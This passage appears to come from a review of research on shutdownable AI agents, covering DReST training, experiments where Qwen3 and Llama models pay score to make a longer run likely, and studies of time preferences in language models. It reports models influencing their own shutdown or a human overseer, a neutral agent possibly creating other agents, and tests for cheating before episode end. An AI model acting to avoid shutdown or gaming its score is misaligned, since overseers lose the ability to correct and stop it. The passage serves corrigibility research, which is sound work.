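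*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proves that such preferences, with some further conditions, lead to neutrality when outcomes are uncertain. A neutral agent never gives up points to make one run length more likely than another. Suppose a short run scores 2 points, a long run scores 10, and each has a 50% chance. The agent could give up 1 point, whatever the run's length, to raise the chance of a long run to 90%. That would increase its expected score from 6 to 8.2 but lower its score for each length, so a neutral agent would decline.

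In the first experiments, on a small grid, DReST agents chose between run lengths almost evenly and collected 90% of the coin value available at the chosen length. Agents with an ordinary reward collected 94% but nearly always chose the longer run. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026) trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. With PPO, DReST agents collected 74% of the available value, compared with 67% for ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing lengths at random reduced overfitting.

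The LessWrong version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds tests on larger language models. The training prompts described a task and offered a good and a bad option for each run length. The test prompts also let the model give up some score to make a longer run more likely, as in the example with scores of 2 and 10.

| | Qwen3 8B, before | Qwen3 8B, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
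|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the longer run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

A model choosing at random would accept a lower score to influence shutdown about half the time, so the fall to 0.30 and 0.23 suggests that the models learned something more specific. An earlier test with a smaller Llama model is harder to interpret because its rate of influencing a human overseer fell from 91% to 47%, which is close to chance. Other tests support neutrality better in Qwen than in Llama. The trained Qwen model was nearly indifferent when influencing shutdown did not affect the score, and favoured it when it raised the score at every run length. The trained Llama model was reluctant even then, as if it had partly learned a rule against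 interfering with shutdown. All these models chose between written options, so the results do not show how an agent would act during a long task.

Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. In the example with coins worth 2 and 4, an ordinary agent earns 4 each time, while a neutral one earns 3 on average. The usefulness scores do not reflect this loss because they compare an agent's earnings only with what it could have earned at the length it chose. Thornley replies in effect that outside such simple environments, neutral agents would act as if they could not change their chance of shutdown, and could still pursue goals well.

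An agent that is neutral about run length could still care about the distant future. Among runs of the same length, it could prefer the one with the best consequences a century later. In the discussion under the LessWrong version, a defender of the proposal accepts that a neutral agent might create other agents if this seemed useful at every possible run length. The defender adds that the agent would not make sacrifices to keep this secret, which should make such attempts easier to notice.

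### Time preferences in existing models

Researchers have also measured time preference directly, mostly by asking models the kinds of questions that economists ask people. *EconEvals* (2025) has a model choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and another sum after a delay of one month to five years, and finds the annual interest rate that best fits the choices. A separate check tests whether the model can apply an interest rate specified in the prompt. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses similar choices and models the value of an option as its reward times a weight for its delay. Each answer is a single token, so researchers can alter the model's internal activity and see whether the choice changes.

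The answers do not always form a consistent preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, at several amounts and delays. Under ordinary discounting, a model should be more likely to wait when the premium is larger or the delay is shorter. Most models did not follow this pattern, including several that reason before they answer.

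Even a consistent answer may reflect people's preferences rather than the model's own goals. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model had to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and a smaller sum in one week. Asked how it had decided, the model replied that it had no preference of its own and had estimated how impatient people typically are in such experiments. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but this one is plausible because the model's training text contains a great deal about human impatience.

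If a language model discounts money at a few percent a year, as people typically do, the size of that rate also makes text a more likely source than the γ used in RL training. If a turn takes a minute, an interest rate of 5% a year corresponds to a γ of about 0.9999999 per turn. A model that applied a γ of 0.99 per turn to money would take one cent today over $10,000 tomorrow, while one that applied γ = 1 would wait any length of time for one extra cent.

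Experiments that vary the discount or the horizon have measured things other than how far ahead the trained model cares. Ayoub and colleagues compared accuracy and response length, Jiang and colleagues compared success within three attempts, and Farquhar and colleagues looked for cheating before the end of the episode. To test whether γ affects how far ahead a model cares, researchers could train two copies on the same tasks, one with γ = 1 and one with γ = 0.99 per turn. They could then offer both copies choices that matter only after scoring, such as whether to spend ten turns on documentation for whoever maintains the code next year. The comparison would need a version in which the documentation takes no extra turns, because a copy that had only learned to finish quickly would skip the ten-turn version whether or not it cared about next year.
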